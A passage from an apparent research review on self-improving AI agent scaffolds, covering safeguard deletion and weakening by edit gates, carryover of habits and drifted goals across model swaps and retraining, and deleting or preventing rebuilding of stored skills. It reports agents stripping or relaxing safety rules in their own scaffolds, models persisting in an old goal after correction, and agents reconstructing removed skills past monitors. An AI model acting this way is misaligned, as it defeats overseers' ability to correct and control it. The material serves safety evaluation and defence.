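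A larger batch of test tasks, the usual way to make a decision more reliable, also detects smaller gains, because z grows with the square root of the batch size. These include gains from deleting a safeguard that is only slightly inconvenient. In one comparison, where asking the owner lowered the success rate by 15 points, all six scaffolds stayed protected under the paired gate with 20 tasks per batch, and none did with 40.

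With 120 tasks, it lost five of six even when the penalty was only 3 points. That result is weaker because the batches drew repeatedly from a pool of 60 ordinary tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 accepted deletions in the 120-task experiments. Before running these loops, So and colleagues had used a simulator to predict the effect of batch size, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern by searching through results. However, their predictions often failed elsewhere, and only 113 of the 177 they registered held.

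*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) analyzes a statistical gate for which the loss from wrongly rejecting improvements shrinks exponentially as the validation sample grows. Whether this makes an agent safer depends on what qualifies as an improvement under the score.

When So and colleagues asked DeepSeek to make the AppWorld scaffold cheaper to run, the model's edits mostly weakened checks and rarely deleted a whole safeguard. One rewrite told the agent to check the account only after using a note whose owner was uncertain or not clearly the requester. When that version was the only safeguard, misuse occurred in 63% of runs, compared with 38% under the original wording. Gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these loops, and seven relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on fresh tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so there was a performance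 incentive to make them.

### The same scaffold under another model

So and colleagues took the final scaffolds from 27 AppWorld loops and ran them unchanged under other models. To separate hidden losses from obvious ones, they compared only scaffolds that were still protected under DeepSeek. Under Qwen3-30B, the ten from loops without a paired test misused logins in 30% of runs, and the six from loops with one did so in 0.4%.

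The difference came mainly from the owner label. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when a scaffold kept the owner label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 runs with the owner label alone, and in 89 of 200 runs without the label. Either the label or the credential check was enough for DeepSeek, but the credential check alone did little for Qwen3-30B. Two safeguards may therefore be interchangeable for one model but not for another.

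Under the stronger models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap between the two groups was only 2.5 percentage points. These models misused logins in 60% and 70% of runs when every safeguard was gone, but almost any single safeguard was enough to keep them safe. The large effect may apply mostly to moves to weaker models, such as when a company sends routine work to a cheaper model. Qwen3-30B was also a poor fit for this work, solving only about 5% of the ordinary tasks.

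Protection can survive a change of model if the editing process selects for it. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) edited a scaffold to resist injection attacks, which plant hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and tested it repeatedly against new attacks. The edits were made for GPT-4o-mini, but when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B used the same scaffold, the share of successful attacks fell from 32.1% to 0.9%. However, if the gate that decides which updates to keep leaves out relevant constraints, it can accept some "whose safety assumptions do not transfer", according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026).

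So and colleagues didn't retrain any model, and therefore didn't measure how often retraining would expose a hidden loss. A retrained model is usually about as capable as before, so the small gap under strong models is the more relevant comparison. However, retraining can change which instructions a model follows reliably, and it doesn't restore instructions the agent has deleted.

Good training can also hide the loss of a safeguard. In a simulated shop, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customer data, even after So and colleagues had deleted the rule requiring it. Suppose the software company's scaffold includes an instruction to run the tests, and the developer retrains the model until it always runs them unprompted. An agent shortening its prompts could then delete the instruction without changing any results. If the company later switched to a model without that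 habit, the scaffold would no longer include the instruction to run the tests.

### Three runs with GEPA

Most of these loops planted deletions to see whether a gate would stop them. To see what an existing optimizer would do on its own, So and colleagues also ran GEPA, a program that improves an AI system's prompts while its weights stay fixed. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop with four steps:

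1. GEPA picks a version of the prompts from a pool. It considers versions that score best on at least one validation task and favors those that lead on many.
2. It runs that version on a few training tasks and collects the scores, written feedback and a record of the work.
3. A language model reads this material and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on the validation tasks.

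GEPA works well for ordinary tasks, and its prompts can transfer between models. Across six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0 with its original prompts, 65.2 with prompts GEPA had optimized for it, and 62.0 with prompts optimized for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

In the AppWorld runs, GEPA could edit the heading of the notes, the note template for each login, the credential rules and a section of task tips. It received scores only for task success. All three final scaffolds kept the credential rules intact, and none caused misuse under DeepSeek. One was identical to the original, but the other two had a rewritten note template that told the agent to log in with the stored details. Under Qwen3-30B, those two scaffolds led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original.

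This harm came from added text, and the margin wouldn't have revealed it because every listed safeguard was still present. A model that So and colleagues used to label weakened safeguards also missed it. The model flagged 17 of GEPA's other rewrites, but 13 of those had made the credential rule stricter.

These runs are case studies, and the misuse occurred on only two of 20 tasks for one scaffold and three of 20 for the other. GEPA's changes also brought no clear benefit on fresh tasks, where the final scaffolds solved 35% to 45%, compared with 40% for the original.

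### Freezing safeguards and testing without them

One remedy is to make the safety text read-only, and the agent can still improve substantially with this restriction. In four loops where DeepSeek could rewrite everything else, the final scaffolds solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 40% for the original. Misuse occurred in none of their runs with DeepSeek and in 1.9% of their runs with Qwen3-30B.

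Deciding what to freeze is harder. In one of these loops, DeepSeek added a tip elsewhere that discouraged "extra profile/account checks", which worked against a frozen rule. In OpsSim, So and colleagues froze only the instruction to ask the owner, and all six scaffolds stayed protected, though success fell by about 5 points. They knew which instruction to freeze because they had tested every combination of four safeguards. Ten safeguards would have 1,024 combinations.

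Another remedy is to test an edited scaffold with each safeguard removed in turn, and to accept the edit only if the scaffold stays protected every time. A scaffold that depends on a single safeguard fails this test. The table compares this approach with other gates in AppWorld, using six loops of planted deletions for each. The averages include scaffolds that ended unprotected.

| Gate | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
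|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, no new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, no new misuse in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

Testing the complete scaffold 120 times kept it safe under DeepSeek but didn't preserve its backup safeguards. Testing it with each safeguard removed in turn preserved more of them, but required 1,228 extra runs in total over the six loops. This second test can also lower task performance when safeguards slow the work. In three-step OpsSim, it kept every scaffold protected, but the scaffolds solved 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% under the greedy gate. The test also doesn't detect changes in wording. DeepSeek weakened the credential check and still passed the test in all three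 loops where it rewrote the text freely.

So and colleagues recommend keeping safety-critical behavior outside what an agent can edit, and retesting the scaffold after a model change. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its own scaffold. It likewise advises developers to keep safeguards outside the scaffold, and to review edited code before using it.

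A frozen rule must also stay in the model's context. Some scaffolds summarize older messages in long sessions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did. *Governance Decay* (2026) shows that this summarizing can silently delete safety rules, and proposes pinning the rules so that they are kept.

The evidence for these remedies comes from two simulated environments, each with one type of harm and four written safeguards. Because So and colleagues chose conditions in which safeguards overlapped and deletions were common, their results don't show how often working agents lose safeguards this way.

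### Safe edits that fail together

An agent can also become unsafe by keeping two edits that are each harmless alone. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose instructions let an authorized group use any bank account in its memory. One edit adds Bob to the group, and another saves the details of a bank account. Together, the edits give Bob access to the account.

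Zhang and colleagues built a scaffold in which established methods, including GEPA and Voyager's method, updated the memory, prompts, skills and tools. They ran the same request with neither of two edits, with each edit alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe with neither edit and with each one alone, and could still do the task after each edit. They tested sets of three edits in the same way, and counted a failure only if every smaller combination was safe.

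| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The 43 unsafe pairs and 18 unsafe sets of three show that such failures can occur without an attacker. They don't show how common the failures are, partly because all the AgentDojo requests were variants of one refund calculation.

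These failures all occurred under one fixed model, Qwen3-32B, once a task brought the edits together, whereas a masked deletion may cause no harm until the model changes. Removing each safeguard in turn wouldn't reveal that Bob can reach the account, because no safeguard is missing. In both cases, though, every edit can correctly pass the gate's test and the resulting scaffold can still be unsafe.

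Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With n items in each of three parts of a scaffold, there are 3n² + n³ combinations that draw on at least two parts. Ten items in each part give 1,300 combinations, and one more item in any part adds 120.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of which items might interact. When a task uses a combination on the map, a monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. This reduced the AgentDojo failures from 22 to 2. The monitor checked about a third of the agent's actions, which added 32.5 seconds per task, compared with 103.9 seconds for checking every action. However, it judged safety by the benchmark's criteria, and a company would have to write its own.

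## Whether an unsafe habit outlasts the model that formed it

Most evidence on whether stored habits survive a change of weights comes from swapping in a different model, which can make a habit look more or less durable than it would be after retraining.

### How a swap differs from retraining

Retraining starts from the old weights and often changes them only slightly. In one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer collects pairs of responses to the same task and trains the model to favor the better one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO to make agents safer. A setting called β limits how far the new model may depart from the old one. The retrained model W′ therefore has much the same knowledge and abilities as W, but a different disposition toward the behavior the training targeted.

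A swap replaces W with V, which may differ in size, maker, training data and how readily it follows notes. Suppose the software company switches to another maker's model, and that model follows the deployment skill and skips the tests. The skill file can evidently pass the habit to a different model, but a model retrained to run the tests might have refused the same instruction.

The opposite error is also possible. The new model might fail to interpret the skill's terse wording, ignore it, and run the tests. The company could then conclude that changing the model had solved the problem. But a retrained model would probably interpret the wording correctly, because its earlier version wrote it.

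The result of a swap can even depend on which of the two models comes first. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write notes on 48 invented histories, then answer questions from each other's notes. Accuracy was 9.9 percentage points higher than with the model's own notes in one direction and 13.3 points lower in the other. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 64.5%, so a model could gain or lose accuracy by inheriting better or worse notes. When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead, swapping barely changed accuracy. The study covers facts, not habits, but it shows that the result of a single swap may not hold for others.

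### Work habits passed on through a history

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model adopts the working habits of the model it replaces. Their agents did series of connected tasks, with each task in a separate session. In one series, an agent bought six products that had to be compatible and fit a shared budget. In others, it planned a trip for a growing group of travelers or answered questions by searching documents.

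One model handled the first quarter, half or three quarters of a series, and another finished it with the same scaffold. The new model received the record of the earlier sessions in its context, including the old model's reasoning, actions and results.

To measure a habit, the researchers compared three averages. Let v_X be the average for the old model X when it does the whole series itself, v_Y the same for the new model Y, and v_X→Y the average for Y after it inherits X's history. The behavioral shift is

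π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

A shift of 0 means the new model works as it would have alone, and 1 means it works like the old model. A negative shift means it moved away from the old model's habit, and a shift above 1 means it took the habit further than the old model did.

For example, Qwen3.5-4B used 3.82 words per shopping search, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, its searches shrank to about 4.5 words, a shift of 0.85. When the smaller model inherited the larger one's history, its searches grew to about 7.9 words, a shift of 0.94.

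Choi and colleagues also tried two ways of editing the history before handing it over. One removed the old model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results, and the other replaced each session's record with a summary. The table shows how far Qwen3.5-27B shifted toward the smaller model's shopping habits in each case.

| Habit | 4B alone | 27B alone | Shift with full history | Shift without reasoning | Shift with summaries |
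|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | 3.82 | 8.18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Searches that copy a listed option | 7% | 39% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Sessions that repeat an identical search | 8% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Replies whose reasoning mentions the budget | 46% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Replies whose reasoning mentions checking | 25% | 32% | 0.99 | −0.48 | −0.89 |

With the full history, the larger model mentioned checking about as rarely as the smaller one. Rarely mentioning checks is the habit in the table closest to the software company's skipped tests. But the two models differed by only seven percentage points to begin with, and mentioning a check isn't the same as doing one.

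Removing the reasoning from the record greatly weakened the habits that appeared in reasoning, but much of the effect on how the model worded its searches remained. The edited record still contained every search, so the model could copy their style. Similarly, a developer who removed only an agent's stated reasons for skipping tests might leave many examples of untested deployments in the record.

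A stronger model usually succeeded less often after inheriting a weaker model's history, and a weaker model usually succeeded more often after inheriting a stronger model's history. The pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs whose earlier sessions had the same successes and failures, so inherited mistakes can't fully explain it.

However, editing the history could also lower task scores. When the smaller Qwen model took over, its average score across the three kinds of task fell from 28.6% with the full history to 14.7% with summaries. The edits had removed useful information or good examples along with the old model's habits. When the larger model took over, its average was 23.7% with the full history and 29.9% with summaries.

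Choi and colleagues therefore designed a method that summarizes only the weaker model's sessions when a stronger model takes over. It did better than passing on full histories in all 16 comparisons that involved repeated model swaps. After retraining, a developer could similarly summarize the records from before the correction and keep later ones in full, but nobody has tested this.

The study covers histories and ordinary work habits. Its agents had no skill library, none of the measured habits was harmful, and the models were swapped rather than retrained. Each result comes from a single run, and the habits were mostly chosen because they clearly distinguished the two Qwen models.

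Skills might have a stronger effect than histories because they turn past work into direct advice. But a history in the context shows the same habit many times, while a skill has no effect until the agent retrieves it. So we can't use the size of the shifts to predict how strongly a skill library would influence a new model.

### Inheriting an unwanted goal

A model can also continue behavior that plainly violates its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The agents were told to maximize profit, but during the simulation they came under pressure from messages to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift. When the whole fund is invested, drift equals the share invested against the instructions.

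GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal over 30 rounds, while the newer models kept to it almost perfectly. When the newer models then took over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs for another ten rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the instructions.

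A developer who tested Qwen3-235B from a clean start, f(V, A₀, x) in the earlier notation, would have found no problem. The model's behavior was unacceptable when it started from the inherited history, f(V, A, x), where A is that history.

In a longer version of the simulation, most models recognized that they should now pursue profit and invested new money accordingly. But they didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held, even though their instructions covered the whole fund. Something similar could happen at the software company if a retrained model tested every new release but left the old untested ones running.

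Menon and colleagues also ran an experiment without swapping models. A model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to favor lower emissions, leaving the record of its earlier work in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched. The experiment resembles retraining in that the same agent received a correction while its past work remained in place, although the correction changed the instructions rather than the weights.

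Qwen3-235B often drifted, even though it ranked just behind the two GPT-5 models at following its main instructions over a conflicting user message. A general test of instruction-following would therefore not have predicted these results, so a developer checking a retrained model would need to test it with the old material present.

### What safety training changes without the old files

No known study has trained a model to be safer and then given it back the skill library it built before the training. Plaut's experiments cover part of this question by measuring how long safety training lasts in a model with no stored skills.

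Plaut used 144 simulated tasks in which legitimate requests carried some risk. In one, a user asked for a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin to be increased but didn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount.

Plaut trained four models for safety and then trained them again purely for helpfulness. The persistence of the safety gain is

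[S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)]

where S is the safety score after each kind of training. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training did no damage, and 0 means that it erased the whole gain. The average was 0.84, and values for individual models and settings ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

In the opposite order, with helpfulness training first and safety training second, models kept on average only 4% to 11% of their gain in helpfulness. This complicates the claim that files are easier to correct than weights, because retraining may remove a behavior from the weights quite thoroughly, at least on this measure.

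The evidence is limited to four fairly small models, one benchmark and one training method. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo the safety gain. The safer models were tested with more training, whereas an old skill would influence them through their context. A model might stay safe under one but not the other.

### Training a model and its skills together

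A developer can also change both the weights and the files, instead of correcting only the weights. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this, which is separate from the skill check of the same name described earlier.

The system runs an agent on test tasks and looks for safety failures. A second model proposes an edit to one part of the scaffold, such as the safety prompt or a skill. The system keeps the edit if the average reward rises enough and none of safety, usefulness or quality of execution gets worse. It then trains the agent's model on successful runs with the resulting skills in its context. After that, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for safe and useful results.

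The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B. AgentDojo hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and AgentHarm gives it harmful requests. A lower harm score is better.

| Version | Successful attacks (AgentDojo) | Tasks completed under attack (AgentDojo) | Harm score (AgentHarm) | Harmful requests refused (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4% | 60.0% | 56.5 | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.8% | 26.5% | 63.8 | 25.1% |
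| New skills only | 0.9% | 60.7% | 16.8 | 77.0% |
| New skills and training | 0.8% | 56.8% | 12.3 | 83.8% |

New skills alone, with the weights unchanged, produced about 90% of the total reduction in the harm score. Reinforcement learning alone made the score worse. Two established methods of safety training did better than reinforcement learning, with harm scores of 33.4 and 34.9, but much worse than the new skills. A second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a harm score of about 15 with the new skills, whether or not it was also trained. Training did raise its refusal rate from 22.9% to 71.9%, and it raised its score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks.

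Mao, Qu and colleagues conclude that training moved the skills' guidance into the model's own behavior. But their main comparisons tested the fully trained model with its skills still available, so they don't show how safely it would act without them. If most of the protection still comes from the skill library, a developer who deletes the whole library to remove one bad skill could make the agent less safe.

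### How stored behavior returns to the weights

Some developers train skills into the weights on purpose, so that the model can use them without loading any files. *SkillCycle* (2026) and similar methods use one model as both student and teacher. The student first does a task without skills. The teacher, with a relevant skill in its context, then rates each piece of the student's reply by whether the skill makes that piece more or less likely. Training moves the student toward the choices the skill favors. *SkillCycle* repeats this while also revising the skills, so the files and the weights keep influencing each other.

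*Experience Funnel* (2026) describes several related methods. One of them, *SKILL0* (2026), removes skill files in stages until none are left. At each stage, it compares the model's success with and without each group of skills, and keeps the most helpful ones for further practice. *SIRI* (2026) discards its entire skill library when training ends.

Some evidence suggests that the skills' content reaches the weights. *SkillScaffold* (2026) took training tasks on which skills had helped a model early on and retested the model on them later in training, without skills. Its success rate was 16.6 to 65.0 percentage points higher on four benchmarks, though the 19.7-point gain on one of them, WebShop, could have been due to chance. Some of the improvement may also have come from ordinary practice, because the model kept training on tasks it had found difficult.

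These methods could train unsafe habits into the model as well as useful ones. *SIRI* trains only on runs in which a skill improved the result, but this filter measures reward, not safety. If the software company rewarded fast deployments, the skill that skips the tests could pass the filter. After training, the library would be gone, and only more training could remove the habit.

Poor guidance from skills can also damage the model itself. *MDSKILL* (2026) reports that unreliable guidance made a model behave worse both with and without the skills, because the same weights produce its behavior in either case. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that skills can contain unsafe generalizations, but its removal rule deletes a skill only after enough evidence has accumulated against it. If the model keeps training while that evidence accumulates,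 it may learn the skill's behavior before the system deletes the skill.

The order of these steps matters when correcting a model. Suppose the developer retrains the software company's model to run the tests, then trains it again on records of its work that include months of deployments without tests. The second round could undo the first, and deleting the skill file afterward would no longer be enough to remove the habit.

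Filtering those records might not be enough either. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher model learns to delete things even when safer options are available, then does harmless tasks, such as listing folders, in which deletion is never appropriate. The researchers train a student model on records of those tasks and test whether it also becomes more likely to delete things. If habits can spread this way, a developer could remove every visible example of a bad habit from the training data and still pass it on.

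### A test with four conditions

To measure how much of a stored habit survives retraining, researchers would need to test the old and retrained weights, each with the old library and with no library. Let H be the share of test tasks in which the agent does harm. The share of the library's harmful effect that carries over is

[H(new, library) − H(new, none)] / [H(old, library) − H(old, none)]

The denominator is the harm the library added under the old weights, and the numerator is the harm it adds under the new ones. A result of 0 would mean retraining had removed the library's harmful effect, and 1 would mean the effect was as large as before. If the old model did harm in 30% of tasks with the library and 2% without it, and the retrained model did harm in 12% and 1%, the share would be 11/28, or about 39%.

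Researchers would have to report all four rates as well as the share. If retraining failed, the new model might do harm in 20% of tasks without the library and 21% with it. The share would then be only 1/28, or about 4%, even though the agent was still dangerous.

Figures from *Practice Makes Unsafe* can illustrate the calculation, although they come from an experiment without retraining. Mao and colleagues found that unprotected agents retrieved unsafe skills in 35.3% of tasks in a new session and did harm in 21.3%. The illustration depends on three assumptions:

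- All the harm comes from following a retrieved unsafe skill, so the agent does no harm without the library.
- Retraining doesn't change how often the agent retrieves those skills.
- Retraining halves how often the agent follows them. This figure is invented.

The old model then follows unsafe skills in about 60% (21.3/35.3) of the tasks in which it retrieves them. The retrained model follows them half as often, about 30% of the time, so it causes harm in about 10.7% of all tasks, half the old model's 21.3%.

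If the same 21.3% of harm came from code that runs without the model, such as the software company's nightly job, all of it would remain after retraining. If half came from written skills and half from such code, the total after retraining would be about 16.0%, or 75% of the original.

The assumption about the source of the harm is only approximate. Without any learned skills, the same agent still did harm in 1.3% of tasks. The 35.3% and 21.3% are also averages over two learning methods with quite different results. According to the study's second judge, agents using AutoSkill retrieved unsafe skills in 42.7% of tasks and did harm in 17.3%. Agents using EvoSkill retrieved unsafe skills in 28.0% of tasks but did harm in 30.7%, so at least two harmful tasks involved no skill that this judge considered unsafe. A real test should record which skills an agent retrieved and which it followed, instead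 of inferring this from the averages.

The experiment should also include more than one retrained model. Researchers could train one with an empty skill folder and another with unsafe skills in its context that are similar to those in the old library but not copied from it. Comparing the two would show whether the model has to practice resisting unsafe skills during training. Also testing a different model in place of the original would show how well such swaps predict the results of retraining. In every condition, researchers should measure how much useful work the agent completes, because otherwise a model that can no longer use the library at all would appear corrected.

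The test would need many tasks. The 21.3% figure is based on 150 tasks per condition, and with a sample of that size, chance alone could make a true carryover of 50% appear to be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

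## Whether stored behavior can be found and deleted

An unsafe habit that survives retraining may still be easy to remove if someone can open a file and delete it. This is the main argument for having agents learn through files instead of weights. But correcting a file involves four separate tasks, and a developer can succeed at one and fail at the next:

1. Find the file responsible for the behavior.
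2. Recognize its content as harmful.
3. Delete it, along with everything derived from it.
4. Prevent the agent from writing it again.

### Finding the responsible file

The most direct way to find out whether a skill caused a failure is to repeat the task without it. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6, changing only the skill between runs. They attributed a failure to a skill if the agent failed with it but passed with no skill or with a similar one. This produced 315 candidate failures, of which 125 remained after they removed duplicates, cases with weak evidence and probable errors in the tests.

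The harmful skills usually looked relevant. In 86 of the 125 failures, the agent got a required part of the task wrong or left it out. An automatic tool agreed with human reviewers about the exact cause in 111 cases. However, the tool started with pairs of runs that had already exposed the skill, so this result doesn't show that it could find one bad skill among hundreds.

Paired runs also need a check that can detect the problem. At the software company, a deployment may succeed both with and without the skill that skips the tests, so the comparison would reveal the difference only if it checked whether the tests ran.

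When an agent fails with a skill loaded, the skill may not be the cause. According to *Demystifying Agent Skills*, agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases with skills. *AECG* (2026) therefore has two independent judges look for a specific passage in the skill that matches what the agent did, and counts the failure against the skill only if both name the same passage. This rule helps avoid blaming good skills, but it can also leave bad ones in use.

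The opposite mistake is to blame the model when a stored memory entry caused the failure. In *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), a log-based audit did this in all 64 such cases. A developer who trusted that audit would retrain the model and leave the entry in place.

The harmful text may also have moved. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) turns some skills into standing rules, which appear in every later prompt, and removes those skills from the skill library. Someone who searched only the library would miss these rules.

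### Recognizing harmful content

A skill can be harder to recognize as harmful than the record it came from. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave a skill-writing system 65 work records containing harmful actions, which the system turned into 264 skills. A DeepSeek model flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills. Part of the drop may have come from splitting each record into about four skills, some of which may not have contained the harmful action. With a second system, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%.

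Descriptions also influenced the model's judgment. In samples of 30 skills, it flagged 36.7% when it saw only their content and 10.0% when it also saw their names and documentation. Reviewers may therefore do better to examine what a skill does before reading its description.

### Deleting everything derived from a file

Ying and colleagues also tested whether deleting the original records removed the behavior. They used the same 25 tasks in three conditions:

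| Condition | Tasks that triggered the unwanted behavior |
|---|---|
| Original records in the context | 68% |
| Skills derived from the records | 40% |
| The same skills after deletion of the records | 32% |

Ten tasks triggered the behavior before the deletion and eight did after it, a difference that could be chance. The system keeps skills in a separate library that the deletion didn't touch, so it is unsurprising that most of the behavior remained. The test shows that deleting a skill's source doesn't delete the skill, but it doesn't show what would happen after deleting the skill itself.

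The percentages also don't measure actual harm, because the agent only selected skills and didn't carry out the actions. A task counted as triggered if automatic checks flagged the selected skill as a violation. All the results come from one model.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with facts. An agent received a message containing a secret code and saved a summary that included the code. The researchers then deleted the message. A single question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, but never from matched agents that hadn't received it. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, they recovered no codes. This was an easy case for deletion, because the test system had a complete record of each summary's sources.

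Real systems can have many more copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a memory system that wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of a database and in backups.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, address this with provenance records, which list the earlier artifacts that each artifact came from. If F is the set of artifacts to delete, the system withdraws

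C(F) = Reach(F)

where Reach(F) is F plus everything the system can reach from it by following those links. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected artifacts available after a deletion, correction or change of tools. MEMOREPAIR left none, which its design guarantees if the provenance records are complete.

Small gaps in those records cause much larger gaps in deletion. The last column below compares the results with a simple model in which an artifact is not deleted if any one of 19 links is missing.

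| Share of links missing (p) | Affected artifacts still available | Simple model, 1 − (1 − p)^19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The number 19 comes from a fit to these results; Zhao and colleagues did not measure it. But it illustrates why nearly complete records may not be enough when artifacts build on one another.

Zhao and colleagues also compared correcting files with correcting weights. They used a small trained add-on to a model, along with stored artifacts that depended on the same outdated information.

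| What they corrected | Later actions that used outdated information | Suppression of the deleted material in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 8.7% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Files only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Correcting only the weights left most of the stale behavior in place because the files remained available, while correcting only the files left the stale material in the weights. The experiment comes close to testing retraining with old files present, but it removed outdated information about tools, not an unsafe habit. The files were easier to correct than the weights. Even completely retraining the add-on, which took 8.4 times as much computation as the method in the table, suppressed only 91.8% of the material.

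### Restoring one file but not another

Restoring the right file may not remove a behavior if another file also supports it. In Tallam's small experiment, about two thirds of an agent's shift from a careful to a decisive style remained after Tallam restored the agent's original description. The full results show a similar pattern in other qualities, which the model gpt-4.1 scored from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Favors action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style | Match with current description |
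|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description with memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The contents of the memories suggest that, after the restoration, the agent may simply have been following saved user preferences. While it was building up the memories, users repeatedly asked for fast answers with few caveats. The experiment had no condition in which the agent collected the same memories under its original description, so it can't show that the edited description influenced what the agent saved.

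Tallam then ran a larger test on models from two companies, using ten tasks and no model as judge. It measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the answer under the original conditions. After the restoration, the answers still differed about 80% as much as before it. But they also differed about as much when Tallam changed only the description and added no memories. Tallam acknowledges that the result could reflect a general sensitivity to any change in the context.

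Neither test combined restoring the description with clearing the memories. Tallam points out that doing both would give the model exactly the same input as in the original condition, so it would behave as it did then, apart from random variation. Resetting every relevant file therefore works almost by definition, provided the developer knows which files those are.

### Preventing a deleted skill from returning

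An agent can sometimes reconstruct a skill after someone has removed it. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how this can happen with leftover material such as old transcripts, archives, memory entries and tool descriptions. The agent might read an old transcript, summarize how the skill worked, write a new version, and register it as a tool. Reading the transcript is harmless by itself, so a check on that step alone would miss the problem.

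Shan and colleagues represent the whole process as

w = (s, t_1, …, t_m, k, e)

Here, s is the leftover source, t_1 to t_m are the steps that transform it, and k is the destination, such as a tool registry, where the skill becomes permanent or usable. The observable effect is e.

OBLIVION first searches places such as the skill registry, memory, files and transcripts for remnants of the skill, and deletes them or marks them as deleted. It then labels anything the agent derives from the remaining material and tracks those labels through later steps. The agent may read or summarize an old archive, but a guard checks any attempt to save a labeled result as a tool or run it.

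The benchmark has 160 simulated cases, of which 88 are attempts to rebuild a removed skill. All 88 succeeded without a defense, compared with 66 under an earlier version of the guard and 10 under the final system. Shan and colleagues designed these cases to test rebuilding, so the results don't show that agents usually rebuild removed skills.

The final result looks weaker when warnings and blocks are counted separately. The earlier guard blocked 8.1% of cases and only logged a warning in another 5.6%. If these rates cover all 160 cases, it blocked 13 and logged warnings in 9, which add up to the 22 attempts it was credited with stopping. The final system also blocked 13 cases but logged 73 warnings. Most of its improvement therefore seems to come from counting warnings as successful defenses, even though a warning lets the agent continue. Shan and colleagues caution that warnings aren't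 evidence of protection in real use.

### Tools for correcting files

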